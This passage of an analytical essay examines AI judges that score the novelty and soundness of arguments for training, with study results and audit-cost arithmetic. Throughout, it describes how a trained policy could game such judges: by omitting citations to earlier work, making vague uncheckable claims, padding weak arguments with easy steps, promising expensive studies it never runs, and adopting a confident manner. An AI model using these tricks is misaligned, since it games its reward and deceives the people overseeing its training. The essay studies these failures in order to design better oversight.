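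Some of the disagreement may come from different criteria rather than model error. The ICLR reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, so a new but trivial idea could deserve a low score from them and a higher one from a judge that considered only newness. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier.

The benchmark is easier than real grading in one respect. The related papers come from each submission's own citations, and Schopf and Färber removed ideas when the reviewers' reasons were not based on the idea or on those papers. These choices probably exclude many cases where an author overlooked or concealed the closest precedent.

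### The same ideas under different prompts

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the developer words the question. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected 154 highly rated ICLR submissions that reviewers considered original and paired each with a less novel idea from the same research area. In one set, the less novel idea was a rejected submission that reviewers had called unoriginal. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written it in a single attempt, given only the name of the area. Six AI judges from OpenAI and Anthropic had to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

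One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. A second prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. Switching to the second prompt changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs with a generated idea and lowered its accuracy on those pairs by 52.6 points, to below 50%.

Ties counted as errors, so GPT-5.4's accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing. The accuracy figures also assume that each generated idea was less novel than its partner. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing who had written what and agreed with the assumption every time, including on 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong.

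The changed verdicts don't depend on that assumption. Two different verdicts on the same pair can both be right, though Sternlicht and colleagues argue otherwise, because one prompt is about what reviewers thought and the other is about what is true. But reviewers would have to be wrong extremely often for this to explain why the verdict changed on more than half of the pairs.

No prompt was best for every judge. When judges assessed the human-written ideas one at a time, removing a warning against trivial novelty from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. (The score is the average of the F1 for novel ideas and the F1 for the rest, and 100 is perfect.) In training, the prompt would normally stay fixed, so its effect would be systematic rather than random, and the policy would learn whatever idea of novelty that prompt produced.

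### Why hiding prior work can pay

Suppose two essays make the same objection, but only one cites the philosopher who made it first. A judge that grades each essay from its text alone may give more marks for novelty to the one without the citation, because nothing in that essay shows that the objection is old.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a small pilot that compared ways of having a model improve research ideas. One method required the model to base each revision on an insight or a paper it had found. Another had the model criticize and rewrite its own ideas without access to the literature. The judge repeatedly counted the first method's citations against it, noting in one case that a paper the idea itself cited had already reported the main hypothesis. It credited the second method with novelty for claims that were bolder and unchecked.

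The pilot covered only three ideas, and the first method also produced much less text, so the pilot can't show how much the citations mattered. But if citing a precedent lowers the score, training makes citations rarer.

Li and Chen also tested a judge that could look things up, using 26 pairs of research ideas. Both versions in each pair started from the same earlier idea. One was the version that the researchers behind a real paper had gone on to develop, with the results removed, and the other was a rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most cases, a model had reconstructed the earlier idea from the finished paper.

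A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, first judged novelty from the text alone. In a second test, which Li and Chen call "novelty, verified", the judge identified what each version claimed was new, searched for earlier work on each claim and decided after seeing the results. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same version when the order of the two was swapped.

| Test | Preferred the researchers' version | Preferred the rewrite | Verdict changed with the order |
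|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, text only | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Novelty, verified | 13 | 9 | 4 |

"Verified" overstates what the test showed. Both rows record one model's preferences, and no expert decided which version was really newer, so we can't tell from the table whether searching made the judge more accurate. The shift could also be chance. Among the pairs with a clear verdict both times, the verdict changed in four, always towards the rewrite. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

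The text-only judge strongly favoured the researchers' version, so that row doesn't show a judge being fooled by hidden precedents either. Li and Chen's reading of the judge's explanations suggests a different problem. The researchers' claims were specific and in a crowded field, so the search found similar work. Several of the rewrite's claims were too general to match anything, and the judge didn't challenge them. A search can therefore favour vague writing, for much the same reason that Cohen's unclarifiable prose is hard to refute.

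### What a literature search can settle

One earlier text that contains the same central step is enough to show that an argument isn't new. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Let *q* be the probability, before searching, that the argument is new, and *h* the probability that the search finds an earlier version if one exists. If the search never mistakes a new argument for an old one, then after an empty search

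P(new | nothing found) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)).

Suppose one argument in ten is new. If the search finds 60% of existing precedents, an empty result raises the probability that the argument is new from 10% to only 22%. If the search finds 90% of them, the probability rises to 53%, so a judge that treated every empty result as proof of novelty would still be wrong nearly half the time.

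The papers a search finds can also mislead a judge. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which related papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, the judge had rated a combination of two known concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. After receiving a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although neither paper contained the combination. In another case, the judge had correctly described an idea as a mixture of known components, but it reversed its verdict because the papers it received didn't contain that mixture.

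Giving judges five related abstracts helped some of them and not others. On the human-written ideas, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7 to 76.4, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches scored 78 on the set with generated ideas, 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 with the ordinary search. The two judges used different models, so this doesn't prove that longer searches are useless. The unlimited search also excluded papers from March 2025 onwards, about six months before the submission deadline, so it could have missed the closest precedents.

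A judge can reduce the reward for hiding prior work by searching for the claims in both essays. The essay without citations then loses its advantage whenever the search finds the precedent. Vague claims need a different remedy, and Li and Chen propose that judges record any claim with no match as unsupported instead of treating it as unrefuted. That would stop vague claims from passing, but it would also mark truly new claims as unsupported, because they have no match either.

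Before searching, a judge might do better to write down what an earlier version of the argument would have to contain. For the objection about Premise 2, it would look for any text containing the claim that nobody could know a person's moral beliefs were all true without already knowing the moral facts. If the judge can't write such a description, the argument is too vague to get credit for newness. None of these studies tested this procedure, and the judge would still have to identify the central step correctly.

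### From research ideas to philosophical arguments

These results all come from computer science, mostly machine learning. Schopf and Färber warn that their benchmark doesn't represent the humanities and may give too little weight to theoretical contributions. The win rates and accuracy figures are therefore poor guides to how well judges would do on philosophy. The problems with citations and vague claims are more likely to carry over, because they depend on what the judge can see rather than on the subject.

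Searching is probably harder in philosophy, because the same step may appear with a different example, in another century's vocabulary, or halfway through a book. Someone who looks for "Aunt Dahlia" will miss an earlier version about a prophet, and a search that returns only abstracts would often miss a step that appears only in the body of the text. But an argument can be written as numbered premises and a conclusion, which gives the judge something more definite to compare than a loosely described research idea.

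Arguments that combine familiar claims are also hard to judge. Both premises of the Aunt Dahlia argument are ordinary kinds of claim, and the argument is interesting only because of what follows from them together. A judge that dismissed every combination of familiar parts would dismiss most new philosophical arguments. But if it credited every combination it hadn't seen before, it would also reward the version about the prophet.

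## Can a new argument earn credit before anyone has verified it?

A search can show that an argument is old, but an empty search is no evidence that the argument is sound. A developer who rewards newness will therefore reward many arguments that nobody has verified. A sceptic could object to this in four steps:

1. Newness is worth rewarding only in a sound argument.
2. A judge that cannot verify an argument responds to its plausibility instead.
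3. Plausibility is a poor guide to soundness where an argument departs from what the judge knows, as a new argument does at its central step.
4. So a new argument does not earn the credit that such a judge gives it.

The conclusion is about the judge's grounds for giving credit, and the argument itself may or may not be good. A teacher who marks essays by tossing a coin will give some good essays good marks, but no essay earns its mark, because the toss doesn't depend on the essay's quality.

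### Is newness worth anything without soundness?

The International Philosophy Olympiad, an essay competition for high-school students, has scored originality since 1993. Contestants have four hours to write on one of four topics, with only a dictionary. Markers consider relevance to the topic, coherence, philosophical understanding, persuasiveness and originality, but the statutes don't specify the weight of each.

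In *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad*, Pfister objects to a rubric that weights the competition's five criteria equally, because an essay with real understanding but no original view would get the same grade as an original essay with no understanding. He also wants to remove the word "persuasive" from the criteria, because an unsound argument can persuade people.

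Pfister doubts that this competition should judge originality at all. One student may work out a radically sceptical view of knowledge alone while another learned it in class, and the markers don't know what each student has studied. AI judges can avoid this problem by comparing an argument with earlier texts instead of with its author's education.

The equal weighting is easier to fix. Let *S* be the judge's score for soundness and *N* its score for newness, both between 0 and 1. The average, (*S* + *N*)/2, gives 0.5 to a sound, familiar argument and 0.5 to an unsound, new one. The formula

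*S*(1 + *N*)/2

gives them 0.5 and 0, and gives 1 to an argument that is both sound and new. It respects the sceptic's first step, because newness earns nothing without soundness.

However, the formula depends on the judge's estimate of soundness. If the judge wrongly gives an unsound argument 0.9 for soundness, the argument earns 0.45 when it is familiar and 0.9 when it is new. The bonus therefore doubles the reward for misjudged arguments that are new, and the judge is probably most likely to misjudge new arguments.

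The best objection to the first step is that unsound arguments can be useful. The Aunt Dahlia argument is unsound, but to answer it, defenders of Hume's principle have to explain whether "Everything she believes is true" is a purely descriptive premise. The sceptic can accept this and reply that the argument deserves credit for raising a good question, not for being right.

### When is plausibility a good guide?

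The sceptic's second step overestimates judges in one way. Zhou's judge could have checked the school arithmetic and still accepted most of the wrong answers. But the step also treats verification as all or nothing, when a judge may be able to verify part of an argument or have evidence about its source.

The third step faces an objection from the practice of science. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, describes three standards by which scientists assess a contribution:

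- **Plausibility:** The contribution must not seem unsound in the light of current knowledge.
- **Scientific value:** This depends on its accuracy, its importance for the wider system of science and the interest of its subject.
- **Originality:** Polanyi measures this by how much the contribution should surprise other scientists.

The first two standards encourage conformity and the third encourages dissent. Polanyi thinks science needs this tension. For scientists to take an investigation seriously, it should largely agree with accepted beliefs, but it may contradict some of them.

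Polanyi gives an example in which scientists relied on plausibility and, in his view, seem to have been right. In 1947, Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that appeared to show hydrogen atoms passing energies of up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. Polanyi says that this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of atomic fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating.

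Polanyi's plausibility differs somewhat from the kind that misleads AI judges. Rayleigh's paper looked like sound work, even to physicists, but they rejected it because its result conflicted with a large body of tested physics. A judge that knows such a body of results can use it to reject bad claims, however well presented.

But when several surprising claims conflict with accepted results, the conflict doesn't show which one is the true exception. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of high merit for a time, and he accepts this as necessary to keep out cranks. Philosophy also has few results as secure as those of physics, so a conflict with accepted opinion is weaker evidence against a new argument there. The sceptic's third step therefore holds in a narrower form. Existing knowledge can help a judge reject bad new arguments but is much less help in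 recognizing good ones.

Wrong rejections may also last longer in training than they do in science. A scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal or wait for opinion to change. Polanyi stresses that scientists exercise authority over each other, with nobody above them. In training, a single judge may mark every text. If it keeps giving an unusual argument low scores, the policy may stop writing that argument, and a later judge that would have scored it higher would have no examples of it to reward.

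### Checking the steps

A judge that can't verify a conclusion may still be able to verify the steps that lead to it. Experts' ratings in LMCA suggest that people can do this for many conceptual questions. Pfister quotes the philosopher Jim Pryor, who tells his students that graders may disagree about the correct conclusion but will easily agree on how well an essay argues for it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend testing models' moral competence by assessing the quality of their reasoning instead of comparing their verdicts with a supposed right answer, because reasonable people can reach different moral verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared verdicts with some reference standard. Only 33 asked models for justifications, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. The field therefore has limited evidence on how well assessing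 the reasoning works.

The objection in answer E to the Aunt Dahlia argument shows what a judge can learn from the steps. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Nobody can know that all of a person's beliefs are true without first knowing that each of them is true.
3. So nobody can know that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true without first knowing that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

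The first claim comes from the original argument, and the conclusion follows from the two claims together. The second claim is false as a general rule. Someone can know that every ticket in a box is a loser because the raffle organizer told them, without looking at any of them. A defender of the objection needs to explain why nobody could learn about Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs in a similar way. One explanation is that deciding whom to trust on moral questions already requires moral judgment.

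The judge can do all this without establishing whether the objection succeeds. It has found the claim the objection depends on and can give credit for the rest. But the claim it can't settle is likely to be the new one, because it can check familiar steps against what it has already learned.

A judge should not let confidence in the familiar steps make up for doubt about the new one. Suppose an argument depends on all six of its steps, and the judge is 95% confident in each of the five familiar steps and 40% confident in the new one. The average is about 86%, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all six are correct is 0.95⁵ × 0.4, or about 31%. A policy trained on the average could raise its score by adding easy steps around a weak one. It would have less to gain from this padding if the judge used the product or had to identify and score the weakest step.

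*Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) offers a related method for research proposals. Its rubric distinguishes unsupported speculation from claims that follow logically from named earlier work, and a proposal can get credit for careful derivation before anyone runs an experiment. This gives the judge something definite to check. But a policy trained with this rubric as its reward may learn to cite a respectable paper and present an unsupported claim as if it followed from that paper, so the judge has to check that it really does.

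Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating reasoning. He expects that people can often evaluate philosophy they could not have produced, and he wants developers to use the best human evaluators before moving on to methods in which AIs help. He also proposes examining both the text a model produces and how the model reasons, using tools that reveal its internal workings. Such tools could help show whether a model reached a conclusion by a trustworthy method, although that method can still lead to a false conclusion.

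Carlsmith also discusses philosophy that extends a familiar concept to new cases, such as deciding which ways of influencing a person count as manipulation. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, and that different people might extend the same concept differently even after careful reflection. A judge can check whether such an argument is consistent, but it can't check the extension as it would a calculation, so its approval would partly reflect whose way of reasoning it had learned.

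Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has the more practical worry that AIs might come to seem better at philosophy without improving enough to deserve trust, and that it could then be hard to persuade people not to rely on them. Training an AI against a judge that overlooks weak steps in an argument would produce this kind of apparent progress.

### Credit for being worth checking

An argument can deserve investigation even if it is probably wrong. The Olympiad's grading system doesn't clearly separate these two judgments. In the first round, a grade of 7.5 or more out of 10 recommends an essay for the next round. Pfister points out that a marker may think an essay deserves more readings without considering it a medal candidate. He proposes that first-round markers choose only between "pass", "undecided" and "not pass", and give exact grades after a second reading.

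A judge could sort arguments in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that an argument is sound, *V* the value of establishing that it is, and *c* the cost of checking it. If the only benefit of a check is finding a sound argument, the check is worthwhile when

*pV* > *c*.

Suppose a sound argument would be worth 100 hours of an expert's time and a check takes three hours. The argument is then worth checking if *p*, its chance of being sound, is above 3%. The sceptic is right that the judge can't estimate *p* well for a new argument, but a rough estimate is enough here because 5% and 40% would both justify the check.

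The judge still has to estimate an argument's value, which is also hard. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, the value of a scientific idea is only weakly observable when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well early credit for research ideas holds up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They started with written proposals for new ways of prompting a language model, which expert reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human researchers had written some of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others.

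Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea, without knowing which kind it was. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

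The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began with higher scores than the human ideas on all four criteria and ended with lower ones, and their scores fell significantly more on each. The final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better, only that the AI ideas lost their early advantage when researchers tried them.

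The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For the excitement scores of AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas that reviewers found more exciting at first tended to score lower on excitement later, although with 24 ideas this could easily be chance. These correlations must be weak partly because reviewers score the same work differently.

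*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea tests the researcher's skill as well as the idea. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the main result here, because the two groups received the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for how closely they followed the original idea.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that before the experiments they often assumed a method would work. One called an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". That is a reasonable judgment of whether the idea is worth trying, but a judge that turned it into a score of 8 for excitement would leave out the condition. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs.

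The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. The second-stage reviewers may have found more earlier work, or the finished papers may have shown more clearly how little was new. Reviewers may also have given ideas lower novelty scores because the ideas had failed. If so, even experts have trouble judging novelty separately from other kinds of merit.

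One AI proposal shows how a policy could exploit this kind of credit. The proposal included a plan to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human ratings. In all, researchers replaced planned human evaluations in six AI ideas and no human ideas. Removing those six didn't change the study's conclusions, but a policy rewarded for exciting ideas could learn to propose expensive studies that it never has to run.

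Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how ideas will turn out, then using the predictions to rank ideas or as rewards. Ranking seems the safer use, because a prediction model that works on ordinary proposals could fail on proposals from a policy trained to score well on it, as Zhou's judge did.

The study's results may not carry over to philosophy or to newer models. The ideas covered a narrow area, and the reviewers were people rather than AI judges. Philosophy also has no direct equivalent of running the experiment. The closest is probably a long, serious attempt by experts to refute the argument, which could take as much effort and be less conclusive.

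### Judging the source instead of the argument

When people can't verify a claim, they often trust it because they have reasons to trust its source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers their arguments, their credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their track records, any evidence of bias, and whether other experts agree with them.

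Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can assess today a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it was right. A person whose predictions keep coming true has shown expertise, even to people who can't follow the calculations.

Conceptual questions rarely reach a point where the answer can be verified, and Carlsmith doubts that philosophical questions ever do. A developer could instead rely on a policy's record in mathematics or forecasting, but success there may not carry over to ethics.

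Track records have another problem in training. All the answers that the algorithm compares come from the same policy, so a bonus *k* for its good record raises the average *b* as much as it raises each reward *r*:

(*r* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *r* − *b*.

The bonus cancels out, so it can't help the policy learn which argument is better. A track record could still help a user decide how much to trust the finished model.

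The same applies to evidence of bias. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives readers good reason to be suspicious of company-funded studies. There is similar reason to be suspicious of text from a policy trained to win a judge's approval, but it applies equally to every answer the judge compares.

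Answers vary in how well their arguments stand up to objections. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other offers none. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but can reasonably take this imbalance as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the novice draws a conclusion about the expert, not the subject.

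A policy could easily learn to imitate this sign. If the judge only checks whether each objection got a reply, training will favour a policy that always has one, good or bad. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can mislead for a similar reason, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that a person's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training that rewards a confident manner gives a policy a similar incentive to adopt one.

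Agreement from other judges helps only under a condition that Goldman states precisely. Let *X* and *Y* be the events that two judges accept an argument, and let *H* be the hypothesis that it is sound. The strength of their combined evidence is

P(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

The last factor measures what the second judge adds. Consider only the arguments that the first judge accepts. If the second judge accepts 80% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, the factor is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. If it accepts 80% of the sound ones but 40% of the unsound ones, the factor is 2 and its agreement doubles the strength of the evidence.

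Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The problem can also arise when judges don't copy each other. Zhou's panel had no such leader, but its members increasingly accepted the same wrong answers during training.

### Credit that the judge can take back

The last reply to the sceptic is that credit can be provisional. Philosophers take an interesting argument seriously before they are sure it is sound, and they lower their opinion of it if someone finds a flaw.

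This works for a published ranking, where an editor can change the score. It works less well for a reward, because the training algorithm has already used the reward to change the policy's weights. A later penalty would make the faulty argument less probable, but it wouldn't exactly undo the first change. By then the changed policy has written other texts, and the algorithm has rewarded some of them. The policy may also have learned a broader habit, such as making sweeping claims.

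A developer can avoid this by withholding the reward until a check is complete, or by saving an earlier copy of the policy and retraining it without the mistaken reward. Both options take time. If checking each idea takes more than 100 hours of an expert's time, as it did for Si and colleagues, a developer could check only a tiny share of the texts a policy writes.

Provisional credit also favours arguments that nobody checks. Someone will probably soon find a clear error in a short argument, which will then lose its credit, but a vague or very long argument may keep its credit indefinitely. Training would then push the policy towards writing that is hard to check, unless the developer gives unchecked arguments no credit.

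### New, worth checking and right

The dispute with the sceptic is easier to settle if the judge gives separate marks for three kinds of credit:

| Credit | What the judge must establish | Can it award this without verifying the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| For being new | The central step is absent from the reference answer, or from earlier work | Yes for the reference answer; only provisionally for earlier work, after a search |
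| For being worth checking | The likely benefit of a check is greater than its cost | Yes, as a rough forecast |
| For being right | The premises are true and support the conclusion | No, though it can credit the steps it has verified |

The sceptic is correct that a judge that hasn't verified an argument's central step has no good grounds for giving it credit for being right, however new or well written it is. But this objection doesn't rule out the other two kinds of credit, because neither implies that the argument is sound.

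Even if a judge can honestly give credit for newness or for seeming worth checking, that credit may still be a bad source of reward. A policy rewarded only for newness can add details about cricket to old arguments, and one rewarded for seeming worth checking can make large promises. It is safer to use both marks to choose which arguments experts should read, and to base the reward on what the experts find. The number of arguments they would have to read depends on how often the judge is wrong.

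Under this scheme, answer E would get credit for being new relative to the reference answer. It is clearly worth checking, because its whole argument depends on one short claim about how people can come to know that someone's moral beliefs are true. The judge should withhold credit for being right until someone has defended that claim.

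## How much checking would a reward for new arguments require?

If experts have the final say, the AI judge is there to reduce the number of arguments they have to read. How much it helps depends on its true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all new arguments that are sound. "New" here means absent from all earlier work. Nobody has measured these rates for new arguments, so the values below are illustrative.

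### Why most accepted arguments could be unsound

Let *s* be the base rate, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Of all the new arguments a policy writes, the judge accepts a share *sT* that are sound and a share (1 − *s*)*F* that are unsound. So

P(sound | accepted) = *sT* / (*sT* + (1 − *s*)*F*).

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 new arguments, 5% of them are sound, and the judge's true-positive rate is 0.8. The judge then accepts 40 of the 50 sound arguments. The rest depends on how many of the 950 unsound ones it accepts:

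| False-positive rate | Unsound arguments accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are sound | Accepted arguments an expert reads per sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 865 | 4% | 23 |
| 0.38 | 361 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.10 | 95 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.0047 | 4 | 90% | 1.1 |

After training, the judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* accepted wrong answers at a rate of about 0.91. In Gonzalez and colleagues' benchmark, the lowest rate at which any judge accepted faulty proofs was 0.38. Neither test involved new philosophical arguments, but both rates are far above what a developer would need.

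At 0.91, the judge accepts unsound arguments at a higher rate than sound ones, so the share of sound arguments falls below the original 5% among those it accepts. An expert would do better to pick arguments at random from the original set.

For 90% of accepted arguments to be sound, the unsound ones may be at most a ninth as numerous as the sound ones. That gives

*F* ≤ *sT* / (9(1 − *s*)) = 0.04 / 8.55 ≈ 0.0047,

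so the judge may accept fewer than one unsound argument in 200. Finding more of the sound arguments barely relaxes this limit. Even a judge that accepted all 50 would need a false-positive rate below 0.6%.

A better policy helps much more. With a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, raising the base rate from 5% to 20% raises the share of accepted arguments that are sound from 30% to 67%. If half of the new arguments were sound, the share would be 89%. But the base rate can fall during training if unsound arguments are easier for the policy to write and earn the same reward.

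### How often would experts have to audit?

Experts may not need to read every accepted argument. They could audit a random sample and penalize the unsound arguments they find, so that writing such arguments no longer raises the expected reward.

Suppose an accepted text earns 1, but an accepted text that an audit exposes as unsound earns −*L* instead. A rejected text earns 0. If auditors never make mistakes and check a share *a* of accepted texts, an accepted unsound text earns on average

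(1 − *a*) − *aL* = 1 − *a*(1 + *L*).

This falls to zero when *a* = 1/(1 + *L*). Experts must audit one accepted text in five if *L* is 4, but only one in a hundred if *L* is 99.

A huge penalty does not make up for rare audits, because the policy learns from the penalty only when an audit takes place. Suppose the policy discovers a new way of fooling the judge and uses it ten times. The chance that experts check none of the ten texts is 11% if they audit one text in five, and 90% if they audit one in a hundred. If they check none, training will have rewarded the trick all ten times. Rare, enormous penalties would probably also make training unstable.

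Real auditors make mistakes. If they recognize an unsound text with probability *d*, the required audit rate rises to

*a* = 1 / (*d*(1 + *L*)).

When *L* is 4, expert auditors who catch 60% of unsound texts must check one in three accepted texts. If they catch fewer than 20%, even checking every accepted text isn't enough.

Auditors may also condemn a sound text, with probability *w*. At the required audit rate, an accepted sound text earns 1 − *w*/*d* on average, whatever the size of the penalty. Careless auditors therefore make more audits necessary and also reduce the reward for good work.

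The AI conference NeurIPS tested how often expert reviewers disagree by sending the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If each committee is wrong with probability *e*, independently and equally often about good and bad papers, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.25 and *e* is about 15%. Auditors with that error rate would have to check 24% of accepted texts when *L* is 4, and a sound accepted text would earn 0.82 on average.

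That estimate is rough because the committees judged interest and importance as well as soundness. It also leaves out mistakes that both committees made, and those are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

So far, the policy's only alternative to unsound text has been a reward of 0. If an ordinary, familiar answer earns *m*, unsound text stops paying as soon as it earns less than *m*, and the required audit rate falls to

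*a* = (1 − *m*) / (*d*(1 + *L*)).

If auditors are perfect, *L* is 4 and *m* is 0.5, experts need to audit only one accepted text in ten. This case is closer to how training works, because the algorithm reinforces only answers that score above the average for their question.

The reward for ordinary answers also discourages new arguments. Suppose the policy can't predict which of its new arguments are sound. With the figures used above, each attempt has a 4% chance of being both sound and accepted. If audits ensure that the average reward for accepted unsound texts is zero, the expected reward for an attempt is 0.04, and a policy that can earn 0.5 with a familiar answer will learn to stop attempting new arguments.

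The developer could raise the reward for accepted new arguments. The reward would have to be 5 to match an ordinary answer that earns only 0.2, since 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. But an unsound argument would also earn 5 until someone caught it. With the penalty still at 4, experts would have to audit 5/(5 + 4), or 56%, of accepted texts. Raising the penalty to 20 would bring the audit rate back to one in five, but a sound argument would lose 25 points if an audit mistakenly rejected it.

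### From audits to hours

Cooper and colleagues report that rating a critique in LMCA took about 5 to 15 minutes when the critique and the position it attacked were both short. At that rate, 2,000 audits would take about 167 to 500 hours, or 333 hours at 10 minutes each. If experts audit one accepted text in five, 2,000 audits cover 10,000 accepted texts.

A training run can produce many more texts than that. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, each small model wrote 300,000 answers. Suppose these were all new arguments, with the same base rate and true-positive rate as before. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.10 would accept 40,500 of them, and experts would need 1,350 hours to audit a fifth of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.91, the judge would accept about 271,000, and auditing a fifth would take about 9,000 hours, nearly seven times as long.

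Ten minutes is probably too low for new arguments. LMCA's raters usually saw critiques of the same position in sequence, so they often didn't have to read the position afresh. They could also see from each critique where to look. Discussion adds more time. Four experts spent seven or eight hours discussing 52 critiques, which is more than half an hour of expert time per critique if all four attended throughout.

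If the parts of an argument can conflict, the time needed to check it grows faster than its length. Six claims form 15 pairs that could conflict, and 60 claims form 1,770. No reader compares every pair, but someone who checks each page separately will miss the problem if a conclusion on page 30 goes further than the result on page 4 supports.

New arguments take longer to check than familiar ones because an expert has to think of the objections instead of starting from the standard ones, and may first have to learn the author's terms. Sound arguments take longest, because the expert can stop checking an unsound one at the first fatal flaw. If most of the texts in a trial are bad, the average checking time will therefore underestimate how long it takes to confirm a good one.

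Checking whether an argument is new takes work beyond checking whether it is sound. Scientific American reports that experts spent days going through a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper. They said that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. An expert could have confirmed every step of those results without noticing that the ideas came from earlier work.

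### What it took to fault two research papers

Kirgis and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research and had the best-qualified people available mark the results. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed it six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

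They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without human help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented the results in the final papers.

The paper with the lower score was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to use signals from inside such a model to detect when it becomes less accurate on new data. After several signals had failed, the agent concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the model's internals. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals it had tried don't work, but he objected that this doesn't show that no other internal signal would. He called the inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

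Any careful reader might have spotted that leap, but spotting other faults required more knowledge. The paper also recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen found that the main text and an appendix described different procedures. One was identical to a method other researchers had already published, and the other was part of a different published method. To see this, a reviewer had to know both earlier papers and compare two distant parts of the new one.

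The other paper was about controlling a language model's personality, for example by making it more formal or cheerful. Its main measure was how often the model used words from a list associated with each trait. Its reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that the agent had trained the model on text typical of those traits, so the measure could be circular. The model might have picked up the vocabulary without much change in personality.

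Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading requires experts on the exact question to spend "days on the review," which is why they could study only two papers. They don't give the number of hours, but if a review took two eight-hour days, 2,000 audits would take 32,000 hours instead of 333. The 32,000 hours exclude the months the reviewers had already spent on the same questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team also spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, but that was to explain why the agents had failed.

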